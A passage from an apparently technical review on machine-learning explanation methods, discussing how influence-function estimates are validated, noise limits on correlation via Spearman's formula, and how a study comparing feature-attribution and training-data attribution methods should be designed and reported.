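Epifano and colleagues suggest that the validation procedure may be to blame. To save computation, both teams measured the "true" effect of removing an example by continuing to train the finished network without it instead of retraining from scratch. On the digits, the test loss jumped around during this extra training, which suggests that the network was leaving the minimum that the influence estimate describes. They also object to rank correlation because it was 0.85 both in a case where the estimated and measured effects matched well in relative size and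 in a case where they clearly didn't. They acknowledge that they could not establish exactly where the procedure fails.

Spearman's formula supports part of their argument. If the measured effects of removal have a reliability of 0.2, even a perfect influence method can't correlate with them above $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. Low correlations in large networks may therefore reflect noisy measurements, poor estimates or both. MAGIC predicts the effects of removal almost perfectly when the seed is fixed, which shows that these effects can be predictable in a deep network once training noise is controlled.

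### What a comparison between families needs to report

Han and colleagues compared one method from each family on a single trained model per task, so their results can't show how much of the disagreement on inference would persist with another seed or method. A new study could train five networks with different seeds, compute both explanations for each, and report how well the map and ranking agree when they come from the same network and when they come from different ones. If agreement is higher within networks, the explanations share something specific to each network, which could be the features it learned or an error common to both methods. Spearman's formula, with reliabilities measured across seeds, suits the agreement between networks. For agreement within a network, the study should measure reliability by repeating each method's random steps with the weights fixed.

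A comparison also needs several methods from each family. The feature-attribution methods should include a plain gradient and a baseline method run with at least two baselines. The training-data methods should include influence functions, a normalized gradient method, and a method based on internal representations. Agreement between the families can then be judged against agreement within each one. If two training-data methods have a rank correlation of only 0.2 with each other, a correlation of 0.2 between one of them and a saliency map is no evidence of a special conflict between the families.

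Finally, the study should report agreement for both the top of the list and the whole list, each alongside its chance level and the result of the randomized-model control. Two random top-ten lists from 10,000 training examples share 0.01 examples on average, so sharing two would be far above chance, but a user who reads only the top ten would still see mostly different examples. Two methods can also correlate highly over all 10,000 examples and share none of their top ten. Pairwise comparisons can measure agreement near the top if the pairs come from the highest-ranked examples and reversed orders count as disagreements.
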